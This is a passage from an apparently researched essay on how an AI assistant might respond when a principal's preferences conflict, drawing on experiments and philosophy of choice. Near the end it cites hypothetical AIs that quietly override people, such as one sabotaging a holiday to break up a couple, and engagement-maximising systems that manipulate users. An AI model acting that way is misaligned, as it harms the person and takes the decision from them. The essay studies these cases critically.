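To see how much the display mattered, Herweg and colleagues showed the same gambles to another 112 people as plain lists of prizes and chances, with nothing to indicate what one gamble would pay when the other lost. Nobody in this group violated dominance, whereas 52% of the main group had done so at least once. The share of people who violated transitivity rose from 28% to 45%, but people were no more willing to call these violations mistakes, and 83% of the clear cases were intentional.

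So the display affected how often people were inconsistent, but it doesn't seem to explain why people in Bonn defended their inconsistencies more than people in Ohio did. An assistant usually decides how to lay out the options, so its layout may have caused the inconsistency. Before objecting, it could show the principal the same flats in a different format and see whether the answers change.

### Retirement plans

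Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, used larger but hypothetical sums. They asked 596 Cornell University students to choose how much they could spend each year in retirement. In one version, a student could settle at age 35 for a certain $100,000 a year, or take a risk and choose again at 50. If the risk had gone well by then, the choice was between a certain $150,000 and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. If it had gone badly, the choice was between a certain $72,000 and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000.

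This gives five possible plans. Students compared them in pairs, in three formats, so each student could have up to three cycles, one per format. The researchers then told students with a cycle that they couldn't work out a ranking from the answers, and invited them to provide one. Students could instead tick a box to say they didn't want to rank the plans.

About 73% of the time, students who returned for a second session agreed to rank the plans. There were 237 of them, and they came back two to four weeks after the first session to go through the whole process again. The average number of cycles per student went like this:

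| | Start of session | End of session |
|---|---|---|
| First session | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Second session | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Students began with 38% of the possible cycles and finished with 5%. The form caused some of that drop, because it didn't allow ties and any completed ranking is transitive, even one filled in at random. The drop is therefore weaker evidence for transitivity than it looks. Students' willingness to rank at all, when they could refuse, is better evidence. The fall from 1.1 to 0.8 between the two starting points also suggests that they had learned something, but most of the improvement disappeared within a few weeks.

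The researchers also looked for choices that changed when they presented the same decision differently. These became less common for every axiom except one, which requires that a decision at 50 not depend on whether the student also has to turn down the safe plan at 35. Students violated it about 14% of the time at both the beginning and the end. Some may have cared about what they had given up, as people who fear regret do.

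When students changed one of these choices, the researchers asked why. About 46% of the time, they said they had made a mistake, which is what Savage said about himself. But 38% of the time, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. If that's right, the experiment helped create the preference in their second answer rather than revealing one they had all along. Students who kept different choices mostly said that the situations were different enough to justify them (57%) or that the options were equally good (25%).

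People can also become more consistent without anyone pointing out a problem. In *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024), 308 people faced the same 15 choices between gambles five times, with no feedback. By the last round, 57.5% chose in line with a single ranking, nearly twice the share in the first round. Some of the improvement in the other experiments may therefore come from considering the options again and have little to do with the axiom.

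### Pressure to please

Telling people that their choices conflict already hints that they should do something about it. Benjamin and colleagues tried to weaken this hint by having students read, before the choices began, about a game-show winner with a preference cycle over three prizes. More than half said they could imagine feeling that way. About half of the pairs that students later reviewed were already consistent, and students who came to both sessions changed those 1.9% of the time, compared with 46% for inconsistent pairs.

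This shows that students didn't change their answers merely because someone asked about them. It doesn't rule out pressure to be consistent, because students saw on the screen which pairs conflicted, and one who wanted to please the researchers would have known which answers to change.

The reversed rules are a better check on this kind of pressure, and they give mixed results. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory, people faced 22 conflicts with reversed transitivity and never changed their choices to fit it. But in their online test of 500 people, which used only independence and its reverse, people changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts for each rule. Many of them may have been confused or felt bound by a rule they had already accepted.

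In the same online experiment, people also answered questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they gave up the rule (36% against 17%), while those who scored above average did each about equally often (27% against 30%). So on the whole, the more reflective people weren't the ones who gave way to the rule. One participant had another explanation, saying the choices that broke the rule were the ones "that troubled me most to choose", and for someone like that the rule was a welcome way to settle a hard decision.

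### Showing a principal their own cycle

An assistant has better grounds for pointing out a cycle than a violation of independence. Most people accept transitivity when asked, and many change their choices when they see a conflict. People who violate independence often know what they are doing and have a reason for it. If a principal prefers a guaranteed sum for Savage's original reason, the assistant could mention the conflict once, but shouldn't assume the principal will want to resolve it.

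How the assistant raises the cycle also matters. Humphrey and Kruse's results show that a one-sided argument can move a third to a half of its readers in either direction, so an assistant that argues only for consistency will get more agreement than it should. It would do better to show the three answers together and say that some people would want to change one, while others would keep all three because there is a good reason for each. The principal should be able to change an answer, reject the idea that the answers must fit together, or leave things alone with equal effort.

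If the principal changes an answer, the assistant should ask why. "I was counting wins and ignoring how small B is" is a good reason to trust the new answer, but "I suppose I should be consistent" is a weak one, especially from someone who never cared about consistency before the assistant brought it up.

None of these experiments involved a choice like the one between the flats. The real prizes never went above $30 in Ohio or €60 in Bonn, and most of the laboratory participants were students. The researchers also picked many of the gambles because they expected people to choose inconsistently between them. A tenant signing a year's lease will probably take more care, and so should make fewer slips. The inconsistencies that remain could be harder to correct, since the tenant has thought about each answer. Or the tenant might see at once that counting criteria is a poor way to choose a home.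 The experiments don't show which is more likely.

These findings are a reason to wait before acting on a changed preference. The Cornell students had removed nearly all their preference cycles by the end of the first session, but most of the cycles were back a few weeks later. If the principal ranks the flats after a conversation about transitivity, the assistant should ask again on another day before it signs anything.

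## When the conflict is between a person's present, later and reflective wishes

If the principal gives a different answer on another day, the change may be more than noise. Some people's wishes change predictably as a choice gets closer. Their ranking of the options can be internally consistent in June and again in July, yet differ between the two months. An assistant that only looks for cycles in what they say at one time will miss this conflict.

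### A preference that reverses as the date approaches

Suppose a principal can have £100 in 30 days or £110 in 31 days. They value immediate money at its full amount and any later money at half, however long the delay. After 30 days, they can choose again.

| When they choose | Value of £100 on day 30 | Value of £110 on day 31 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 50 | 55 | £110 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 55 | £100 |

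Impatience alone doesn't cause this. Someone who halves the value of money for every day of delay is far more impatient, but would choose the £100 both times, because the £110 always comes one day later. Rasmusen (2012) explains in *Internalities and Paternalism* that people's plans stay consistent if the discount for waiting from one date to the next stays the same as those dates approach. If the discount depends on how far away the dates are, their plans can change, and economists call such preferences time-inconsistent.

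An exploiter can profit from the reversal. Suppose the principal is due to receive the £100. On day 0 they would pay £4 to swap it for the £110, which is worth £5 more to them. On day 30 they would pay £40 to swap back, because the £60 this leaves them is worth more to them than the later £110, which they then value at £55. They end up with the £100 they started with, less £44 in fees. As with the flats, an assistant can warn them about the loss, but sticking to either choice would prevent it, so the warning gives them no reason to prefer one choice over the other.

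### The planner and the later chooser

There is some reason to side with the person who planned ahead. *Dynamic Choice* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007) describes someone who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever the time comes, prefers to spend the money on one more small treat first, and so may never save anything. The planner's view is also steadier. The principal in the example prefers the £110 on every day before day 30, and may well wish afterwards that they had waited. But that steadiness isn't strong evidence that the planner is right, because only one day can be the day of the choice, and the days before and after will always outnumber it.

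In Rasmusen's example, someone commits today to climbing Mount Everest without oxygen next year so that they can boast about it at a party tonight. Here it is the planner who gives too much weight to an immediate pleasure, and the later self who faces the danger. The planner choosing between £100 and £110 had nothing immediate at stake, which is a better reason to trust them than the fact that they planned ahead.

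In other cases neither self looks foolish. In *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, Sugden (2018) imagines planning on a Friday to spend a sunny Saturday cleaning the patio and tidying the shed. On Saturday he feels the sunshine and goes to the beach for crab sandwiches instead. The weather is as forecast, so he has learned no new facts. The owner of the seaside café expected people to change their plans and bought extra crab on Friday.

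Rasmusen, quoting the economists Bernheim and Rangel, mentions American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic is coming from the right. They want to get across safely both before and during the crossing, so looking the wrong way is plainly a mistake. Sugden's Friday and Saturday selves, by contrast, want different things. An assistant could remind him of the shed, but the reversal alone doesn't show that either self is wrong. The assistant would need further evidence, such as the principal's regret after similar Saturdays.

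### The self-torturer

A person can also end up in a situation they hate without ever changing their mind. The philosopher Warren Quinn described such a case in *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990). A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0, which is painless, to 1,000, which is excruciating. Once a week he can try all the settings, but he must then return to the one he was on and decide whether to go up by one. He gets $10,000 for each increase, but he can never permanently go back down.

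He can't feel any difference between neighbouring settings, so each week he prefers to move up one setting and take the money. If he always acts on that preference, after about 19 years he will have $10 million and be in agony. He would then give back all the money to return to setting 0, so his preferences form a cycle through all 1,001 settings. Quinn thought most of us are a little like this man, because one more bite of food gives us pleasure and doesn't visibly change our weight, but a great many bites do.

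An assistant has a stronger objection here than it had with the three flats. The principal lost money on the flats only because somebody charged for the swaps, but the self-torturer can end up worse off without anyone exploiting him. If he follows his preference every week, he reaches a setting he ranks below the one he started from. The assistant can tell him this in the first week without mentioning transitivity, because it needs only his own comparison of the two settings and a prediction of what he will do.

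The assistant should be careful how it puts this, though. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou argues in *The real puzzle of the self-torturer* (2015) that it is misleading to say that the man's rational choices lead him to an option that serves his preferences worse than his starting point. As with the flats, wherever he stops, he will like some alternative better, since he ranks even setting 0 below setting 1. Setting 1,000 is a disaster because life there is unbearable.

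### Where to stop

The man can know that the last setting is terrible and still not know where to stop. Suppose he prefers setting 0 to every setting above 400. If an assistant objected only when the next step would leave him worse off than at the start, it would let him go to 400, where $4 million barely makes up for the pain, even though he might have been much happier at 100.

Andreou (2023), in *Instrumental rationality and proceeding acceptably over time*, proposes a standard that doesn't need a ranking of all the settings. She distinguishes people's preferences, which come from comparing options with each other, from their judgements about which category an option belongs in, such as "terrible", "satisfactory" or "great". Although the man's preferences go round in a circle, he might still call the low settings satisfactory, the middle ones great and the high ones terrible. Andreou's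 rule is to choose an option that is at least as good as every other, if there is one. If there isn't, an option is acceptable only if it falls squarely within the best category available.

This rule is stricter than looking for something good enough, because the man shouldn't stop at setting 0 if it is satisfactory and setting 20 is great. It can also be more lenient, because if every option is either bad or terrible, a bad one is acceptable. The rule could help with the flats too. If the principal calls A great and the others merely fine, the assistant has a reason to rent A, even if the principal still says they would rather have C. If they call all three good, any of them will do.

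Defenders of standard decision theory instead deny that a rational person would prefer the next setting every time, as Budolfson (2024) explains in *Rationality, Choice Theory, Self-Torture, and Coherence*. Suppose each setting adds one unit of pain, and the money from n payments is worth 20√n in the same units, so each payment is worth less than the one before. The man's overall position is then 20√n − n.

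| Setting | Value of the money | Cost of the pain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| 121 | 220 | 121 | 99 |
| 400 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 1,000 | −368 |

On these figures the best setting is 100. Going up to 101 adds pain that slightly outweighs the money he gains, so it is a mistake to prefer 101, even though the loss is only 0.0025 units and he can't feel it. But Budolfson also describes a person who starts at the best setting and has a single chance to go one higher. They would gain $10,000 and notice no extra pain. It seems reasonable to take the money, even if it would leave them very slightly worse off overall.

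In practice the man doesn't know his own figures. After trying a setting for a few minutes, he still won't know what it's like to live with, or how much another $10,000 will mean to someone who is already rich and in pain. Budolfson therefore thinks that neither Andreou's theory nor the standard one gives the man much practical help at the start. He advises continuing until you can tell that you have passed the best point, and then stopping. With the figures above, the man would lose little if he noticed in time, since at setting 121 he has lost only one of his 100 units.

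He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so an assistant should ask him every few weeks to compare his current setting with one 50 steps lower. Some philosophers, including Michael Bratman, would also have him choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, partly because he would regret not doing so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman reply that he doesn't need a plan as long as he stops in time. Someone who takes a break from writing a memo to browse the web can always browse for one more second, but doesn't have to decide beforehand which second will be the last.

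### Learning from impulsive choices

So far, the principal has told the assistant what they want at each point. Many systems instead infer this from behaviour. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare these systems to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten a whole bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away.

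Their model divides a user of an online platform into two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. System 2 thinks ahead. After each item, system 1 is hooked with probability p, in which case the user goes straight on to the next item. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Every item also takes up time that would be worth W elsewhere. If the user visits at all, then on average:

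Length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Benefit to system 2 = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items that system 2 wanted and the second covers those the user consumed only because system 1 was hooked. Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5, so that system 2 wants two items on average. The platform then makes its content harder to put down:

| Chance that system 1 is hooked (p) | Average length of visit | Benefit to system 2 |
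|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | no visits | 0 |

If a platform judges its content by the length of visits, it will seem to be improving until users suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the platform can change only p, the value that produces the longest visits always leaves the user with no benefit. If the platform had instead raised q to 0.8 and kept p at zero, visits would still have averaged five items, but the benefit would have been 10 instead of 1.

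This happens even though the platform in the model is trying to make its users happy, because it assumes that people do what they want to do. An assistant with good intentions could make the same mistake if it inferred what its principal wanted from how long they kept talking to it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how much time they meant to spend and comparing that with the time they spent. In the third row of the table, the intended amount would be two items and the actual amount five.

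Not every appeal to impulse is harmful in the model. Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, and up to a point the enjoyment can outweigh the lost time. But the model isn't evidence that system 2's preferences should take priority, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume from the start that they are the person's actual preferences.

### Steering an algorithm against one's own impulses

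A user who knows about the problem could try to teach the algorithm what they really want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In one of his examples, a woman wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her and keep her listening longer. System 2 determines whether she accepts a recommendation, and system 1 determines how long she then listens. The algorithm's objective is to keep her listening for as long as possible, and it infers what kind of listener she is from what she accepts and refuses.

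If she accepts everything, nothing leads the algorithm to stop recommending the singer. She has to refuse the singer often enough that calm music leads to more listening overall. If the singer holds her attention twice as long, she must accept the singer less than half the time. But she gives up some enjoyment each time she refuses.

Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time and the singer is worth 8. If she refuses the singer once and gets calm music from then on, she gets nothing the first time and 10 each time after that. If she never refuses, she gets 8 every time. Over five recommendations both come to 40, so refusing pays only if she looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general, where r is the value of each kind of music to her, her horizon must be longer than:

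r(calm) / [r(calm) − r(singer)]

If she looks less far ahead than this, her best choice, by her own short-sighted calculation, is to accept the singer every time. Shirali describes this as the algorithm aligning the user with its objective. The closer the two options are in value, the further ahead she has to look. She would have to look ten recommendations ahead if the singer were worth 9, but only two if the singer were worth 5.

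How much foresight the user needs also depends on the algorithm's other users. This threshold applies when they make the singer a strong default. If enough of them share the user's taste for calm music, the algorithm can recommend it from the start, and she doesn't need the same foresight.

A button for showing disinterest helps her even if pressing it is a slight nuisance, because she can reveal her taste without turning down so much music. If pressing it lowers her utility by 1 and the singer holds her attention twice as long, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5.

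These results come from a mathematical model in which users know exactly what each option is worth to them and the algorithm can predict how each kind of user behaves. The model still shows what a principal gains from an assistant that acts on what they say they want. They can ask for calm music while they work without having to prove they want it by refusing songs they like. Shirali also applies the model to chatbots. If a chatbot earns money from every message, an engineer who wants a quick answer has to steer it much as the listener steers the music.

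### Coherence between layers of preference

*Constructive Alignment*, a 2026 proposal by Kanwal and Tran, would require an AI to limit, among other things, conflict among a person's own preferences. They divide these preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values. Someone might take on more work to support their family, then find that it leaves no time for them. An AI could encourage that person to revise the goal so that it again serves their commitment to their family.

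Kanwal and Tran measure how much the layers disagree at each moment and add this up over time:

J = Σ γᵗ D(t)

D(t) is the disagreement at time t, and γ, which is at most 1, can give later conflicts less weight. The AI may follow a course of action only if J stays below a set limit. One way to measure D is to count the pairs of options that appear in opposite orders in two layers. If a principal ranks three flats A, B, C by their wants and C, B, A by their values, the count is three.

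The rule is attractive because an assistant can apply it without deciding which layer is right. But somebody has to choose the measure and the limit. The sum also includes conflict that the AI did nothing to cause, so a principal who was already badly torn could exceed the limit whatever the assistant did. An AI can also reduce the conflict by weakening either side, for example by leading the overworked parent to stop caring about their family.

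Kanwal and Tran have other requirements that should help to rule this out, including limits on manipulation. They also require the person to endorse the whole course of events when looking back from the end. That could stop an assistant from satisfying a want that the person will soon regret. But it lets the person's final preferences override their earlier ones, much as a binding plan lets their first preferences override later ones, and the assistant may have helped to shape those final preferences.

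### Whose wishes to serve

An assistant could side with a person's reflective wishes, as Kleinberg and colleagues do. This is most convincing when the person agrees. A smoker who says at breakfast, after dinner and with a cigarette in hand that they want to stop has told the assistant which wish they identify with. It is less convincing when the assistant only assumes that the person's calmer wishes are their real ones. Sugden points out that evidence that impulse affects a choice doesn't show that careful thought would reveal what the person truly values, since there may be no true value to find.

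Sugden proposes the opposite view, that a person is a "continuing person" made up of the selves who choose at each moment. Each self is responsible for the choices that fall to it. Sugden has the authority to go to the beach on Saturday, just as he had the authority to buy patio cleaner on Friday. A continuing person identifies with both decisions, so neither needs correcting.

Sugden illustrates this with people who have one unit of wine and one unit of money to last two periods, where money stands for everything else they consume. In the first period they care three times as much about money as about wine, and expect this to continue. In the second they care three times as much about wine as about money. Traders who foresee the change buy half a unit of wine from each person for half a unit of money, and later sell it back at the same price. Competition leaves the traders with no profit,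 so nobody pays for changing their mind, and in each period people consume the mix they want at the time. Judged by their first-period preferences, though, they end up worse off than they would have been without the traders, because they later drink far more wine than they had planned. Sugden accepts that markets serve people's wishes at the moment of choice rather than their plans.

His view suits the day at the beach better than the self-torturer. Each week the self-torturer chooses between neighbouring settings, so a continuing person would have to identify with all 1,000 steps. The self-torturer's strongest preference, for setting 0 over setting 1,000, never comes up as a choice, because he can't turn the device back down. An assistant that served only the self choosing each week would never act on that preference.

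A third approach is to treat both the present and later selves as the principal. Rasmusen describes two ways to do this, both borrowed from the economics of groups. One is to make only changes that leave no self worse off by its own preferences. For example, someone may not bother to save because they know they will spend the savings next year, leaving nothing for the year after. A limit on next year's spending could suit all three selves. The other way is to allow any change in which the winners gain more than the losers lose. If a later self would pay $20,000 to prevent a vice that the present self values at $5,000, this second test favours stopping it, but the first does not unless the later self compensates the present one. That payment may be impossible if the person can't borrow against future income, and it may not please the present self, who also cares how the later self will live.

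Kulveit and Hadshar (2023), in *The self-unalignment problem*, argue that AI developers can't put this question off. They picture a person as a set of parts with different goals and a process that turns those goals into actions. "What the person wants" could mean what the process produces or what the parts want, and they think an AI could go badly wrong with either. In one example, someone asks an AI to make them more productive, and it makes them stop caring about their friends, family and hobbies because that serves the request. In another, someone asks for a nice place to go on holiday with their partner. The AI works out that, after enough reflection, the person would want to leave their partner, so it books somewhere horrible to bring on the break-up.

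They also think that appealing to preferences about preferences doesn't help, because the two levels could settle into many different stable combinations. They conclude that if developers have no explicit plan for handling people whose preferences conflict, almost anything could result.

In both of their examples, the AI acts on its theory of the person without mentioning it. An assistant could instead say, "You asked for a nice holiday, but you've told me twice that you're thinking of leaving him." The person could then say which wish should count, but the answer would come from whichever self was present when the assistant asked.

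## Whether the assistant or the principal decides

Suppose the principal's preferences about the three flats still form a cycle after every check, and somebody has to sign a lease this week. The assistant could pick a flat itself or leave the choice to the principal. Economists have argued for more than 20 years about the similar question of whether governments and employers may steer people whose choices are inconsistent.

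### The case for the assistant

The principal needs somewhere to live, but any flat the assistant rents will go against one of the principal's preferences, so someone has to decide which one to give up. The assistant may seem well placed to decide, since it remembers everything the principal has said and never gets tired.

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a well-known argument of this kind about a cafeteria. Customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent on the counter, and the director has to put something at the front. She could arrange the food as she thinks best for them, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein argue that the customers have no firm preferences for her to follow, because their choices depend on the display. They conclude that a well-meaning director should do what she thinks is best for her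 customers. In *Nudge* (2008) they add that the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

An assistant that shows someone flats is in the director's position, because the order in which it shows them can determine which one they take. But the argument proves only that the director can't avoid influencing her customers, and she could still avoid steering them, for instance by rearranging the dishes at random each day. The assistant can do better by explaining how the order affects the outcome and letting the principal look at all three flats together.

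### Latent preferences

Thaler and Sunstein want to make people better off by their own judgement, so they need a judgement that doesn't change with how the options are displayed. They look to what people would choose if they had complete information, unlimited ability to think, and perfect attention and self-control. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) reviews several methods economists have proposed for working out these latent preferences.

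Infante and colleagues describe a doctor treating an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about hypothetical treatments, but the answers don't fit expected utility theory. The economists Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker, who regard that theory as the right standard, would rather interview the patient and ask them to reconsider. When that isn't possible, they propose fitting a psychological model to the survey answers. The model has one part for how the patient distorts probabilities and another for how much more weight they give to losses than to equal gains. The doctor then removes both supposed biases and uses the preferences that remain to choose a treatment.

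In a simple version, an operation will make the patient's health either one unit better or one unit worse, and the survey shows that the patient counts losses double. If p is the chance of success, the patient would want the operation only if p > 2(1 − p), or p above two in three. A doctor who counts losses and gains equally needs only p above one in two. If the chance is 60%, the doctor will operate, although the patient's answers imply that they would refuse. The doctor's decision corrects a mistake only if minding losses more than gains is a mistake, and the survey can't show whether it is.

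Infante and colleagues object that there may be no latent preference to recover. They imagine an ordinary man called Joe, who chooses cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. They compare him with SuperReasoner, who has the same feelings as Joe but also has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows how each food would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it, but this doesn't tell him how much health to give up for how much enjoyment. If reasoning leaves that open, he makes no mistake by taking whichever food is at the front, as Joe does. If rationality also required him to settle on one preference and keep to it, he might have to pick one arbitrarily, and it would be odd to say that Joe had held that preference all along.

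The objection doesn't apply to every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that people who buy the same energy on a needlessly expensive tariff have probably made a mistake, because it is safe to assume they wanted to pay less. An assistant could rank the tariffs by price, but it has no such ranking for the flats, because even a principal who remembered every rent and journey time perfectly would still have to decide how much a shorter journey was worth.

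Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, presents the problem as a dilemma. If latent preferences exist in a person's mind, then everyone who chooses inconsistently is acting against their better judgement, like a smoker who has decided to quit but lights up anyway. This poorly describes a principal who can give a good reason for each answer. If latent preferences are instead what the person would want under ideal conditions, they may be a poor guide to what the person wants now. For example, someone who already had all the information in the world might not want to read, but that has no bearing on whether they would like a book today.

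### The case for the principal

Sugden (2008), in *Why incoherent preferences do not justify paternalism*, rejects the claim that someone has to choose between a person's conflicting preferences on their behalf. He argues that markets work by mutual advantage, which doesn't require anyone's preferences to be coherent. Oliver (2024), in *On choice inconsistency*, quotes Sugden's view that a person benefits from being able to get what he wants "when he wants it and is willing to pay for it". For example, a landlord can let flat C to a tenant who wanted flat B yesterday without working out which one the tenant really prefers.

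This answer works well for a shop, where the customers do the choosing. It is less useful to an assistant that has to sign a lease on a flat while the principal is on a plane. It also seems to allow all three of the letting agent's swaps, since the principal gladly accepted each one.

Oliver makes a different argument, that it is often wrong to treat an inconsistency as an error. An outsider usually can't tell which of two conflicting choices is wrong, and perhaps neither is. Suppose a guest is offered one plain biscuit and one chocolate biscuit, and politely takes the plain one. If there had been two chocolate biscuits, the guest would have taken one of those. Anyone who recorded only the choices would see an inconsistency, but the guest is being considerate in both cases.

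Oliver also doesn't trust people's calmer answers to settle the matter. A smoker who says on reflection that they want to stop may be saying what they think the questioner wants to hear, or overlooking what they enjoy about smoking. An assistant that gets a thoughtful answer from its principal should consider both possibilities.

Oliver makes two exceptions. One is a clear misunderstanding, such as a British shoe shop that orders from an overseas manufacturer without realising that the sizes are American. The other is manipulation. A shopkeeper might put full-price biscuits next to discounted packets of the same brand to make the discount look better, and Oliver thinks that governments may sometimes restrict such tricks. This second exception is in tension with his main argument. If it is reasonable for people's surroundings to affect what they want, arranging those surroundings on purpose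 doesn't make the customer's choice any more mistaken. The objection is to the shopkeeper's conduct. An assistant can act on that kind of objection without deciding what the principal truly prefers. For example, it can tell them that the letting agent showed them a damp basement first to make flat B look good, though they may still want B.

A clear mistake doesn't automatically give someone else the right to correct it. Thoma asks why, if we defer to people's possibly mistaken views about what is good for them, we shouldn't also defer to their mistaken views about how to get it. If a principal has chosen a flat based on a wrong journey time, this is a reason for the assistant to tell them and let them respond, instead of quietly renting a different flat.

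### When there may be no right answer yet

Thoma (2026) grants in *The precision fallacy* that rational people have consistent preferences, but still argues against choosing for people whose preferences are inconsistent. One example is someone whose preferences about three flats form a cycle because, like the principal, they count advantages. Thoma accepts that this person ought to settle on one ranking, partly because an estate agent could otherwise charge them a fee every time they changed their mind. But it doesn't follow that they ought to settle on any particular ranking, and until they have settled on one, there may be no fact about which flat is best for them.

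An adviser who calculates a precise answer anyway can do harm in two ways. They may correct people who have done nothing against their own interests, such as someone who keeps switching between two flats at no cost. They may also use their own values to settle what the person's preferences leave open. Thoma finds signs of this in the common assumption that shoppers really prefer healthier food, and in methods like the one for the unconscious patient, which push people towards a neutral attitude to risk. An assistant that resolved every conflict in favour of a shorter commute would also be using its own values.

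In the earlier paper, Thoma defends a more cautious method, which the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel devised. It discards any choice that rests on a clear misunderstanding. It then counts X as better than Y only if the person never chooses Y when X is available, and otherwise leaves the question open.

The principal's answers about pairs of flats still form a cycle under this rule, so the assistant also has to ask for a choice from all three. If the principal takes C, they have chosen it when B was available, so B no longer counts as better than C. A still counts as better than B, and C as better than A, so C is the only flat that no other flat beats. If they had taken A or B instead, that flat would have been the unbeaten one. For this cycle, the method amounts to letting the principal choose. If they were asked repeatedly and chose each flat once, the method would give no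 ranking.

Thoma notes that economists could ask people to resolve their own inconsistent preferences instead of reconstructing those preferences for them, but that this is impractical for a whole population. An assistant has only one principal to ask, so the main practical reason for inferring latent preferences doesn't apply when the assistant can reach the principal.

### The norms of a good assistant

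Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers train an assistant to meet the standards of its role rather than to satisfy a person's preferences. They suggest that a good assistant doesn't claim to be certain what someone wants, or assume without good reason that a preference from one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it gives the person the information they need and leaves the choice to them, without pretending to know which option is better. It also lets the person's values change over time without manipulating them.

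These standards give the assistant something to follow when the principal has no consistent ranking. They aren't the principal's own, since Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society has to agree on them, but they concern how to help someone rather than where that person should live. One standard they describe is that a person's values can take priority over their immediate requests. This needs careful handling, because an assistant could use it to overrule a request based on its own theory about the person's values.

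They also accept that a single score for each option can work well in narrow tasks, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to weigh cost against quality. The assistant therefore needn't treat every grocery purchase as a hard choice. But staying neutral between the flats doesn't settle which one to rent, and the assistant still has to decide when a choice is important enough to interrupt the principal.

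### Act, ask or do nothing

Benavoli and colleagues analyse this decision with a model that builds on earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In their model, an assistant has found an option that may be better than the person's current one. It can adopt the new option, do nothing, or let the person decide. It aims to do what is best for her but isn't sure what that is.

Suppose a move to another flat is equally likely to be worth £100 a month more to the principal than staying, or £60 a month less. Moving them without asking is worth 0.5 × £100 − 0.5 × £60, or £20 a month on average. If the assistant asks, and the principal always judges correctly, the principal will move only when the new flat is better.

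| Response | Average benefit per month |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | £0 |
| Move the principal without asking | £20 |
| Ask a principal who misjudges 20% of the time | £34 |
| Ask a principal who always judges correctly | £50 |

If the principal misjudges with probability e, asking is worth £(50 − 80e). This is more than £20 when e is below 37.5%, so asking can be the best choice even when the principal is quite unreliable.

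Benavoli and colleagues prove that asking the person is never worse than the alternatives if she always judges correctly and there is no penalty for asking. They also ran 1,000 simulations with a person who sometimes makes mistakes. In these simulations, an assistant that made a single best estimate of her preferences, without measuring its uncertainty, never left the decision to her.

When an assistant is penalised for asking questions and feels certain, it won't ask even a person who never makes mistakes. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that people who want to stay in charge shouldn't penalise an assistant for asking. But a company that charges by use may have a reason to make its assistant consult people too often, because it earns more from a long series of small suggestions than from one good one.

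### What a question about the flats is worth

Suppose that one of the three possible repairs to the principal's cycle is right, the assistant has no idea which, and a wrong one costs the principal £40 a month, or £480 over a year's lease. An assistant that guesses will be wrong two times in three, so its expected loss is ⅔ × £480 = £320. A short question that always produced the right answer would save that amount on average. If the principal's answer is right with probability q, the question is worth:

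£480 × (q − ⅓)

This is £176 if the principal's answer is right 70% of the time, which easily justifies a few minutes' conversation, but zero if the principal does no better than chance.

The weak point is the £480, because the cycle provides no measure of how bad a wrong repair is. It doesn't even show that any repair is wrong. The principal has said how much they would pay to switch from each flat to the one they prefer to it:

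| Flat rented | Flat they would rather have | Value of switching, over a year |
|---|---|---|
| A | C | £720 |
| B | A | £480 |
| C | B | £300 |

For every flat, there is another the principal prefers, so the assistant can't treat one as correct and measure the others against it. Choosing C because its shortfall is smallest is the same as dropping the weakest preference. That is only one of several reasonable rules, each of which favours a different flat.

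To call a repair wrong, the assistant needs a standard from outside the cycle. A natural standard is the principal's considered answer, which is the flat they would choose once they had seen the cycle and had the facts right, and would still choose a few days later. By this standard, a repair is wrong if it puts any other flat first, and its cost is what the principal would then pay to switch to the flat they prefer. The £480 is the assistant's estimate of that cost before it asks the principal.

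This standard changes the reason for asking. In the model, the person already has a view about what each option is worth to her, even if she acts on it imperfectly, and the assistant tries to find it out. If Thoma is right, the principal may have no such view until the question leads them to form one. In that case the assistant can't guess wrong, so asking prevents no loss. The remaining reason to ask is that the choice belongs to the principal. That reason holds even if the assistant becomes so good at predicting their answer that it no longer needs to ask for the sake of accuracy.

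### Four ways to respond

| Response | When it is suitable | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and say nothing | Trivial choices | The principal never learns that the assistant chose |
| Choose and say so | Choices the principal can easily undo | The principal sees the message too late |
| Ask first | Costly or binding choices, with time for a reply | The question wastes time or sways the answer |
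| Refuse to choose | Binding choices, when the principal can't reply and waiting is cheap | The principal loses every option |

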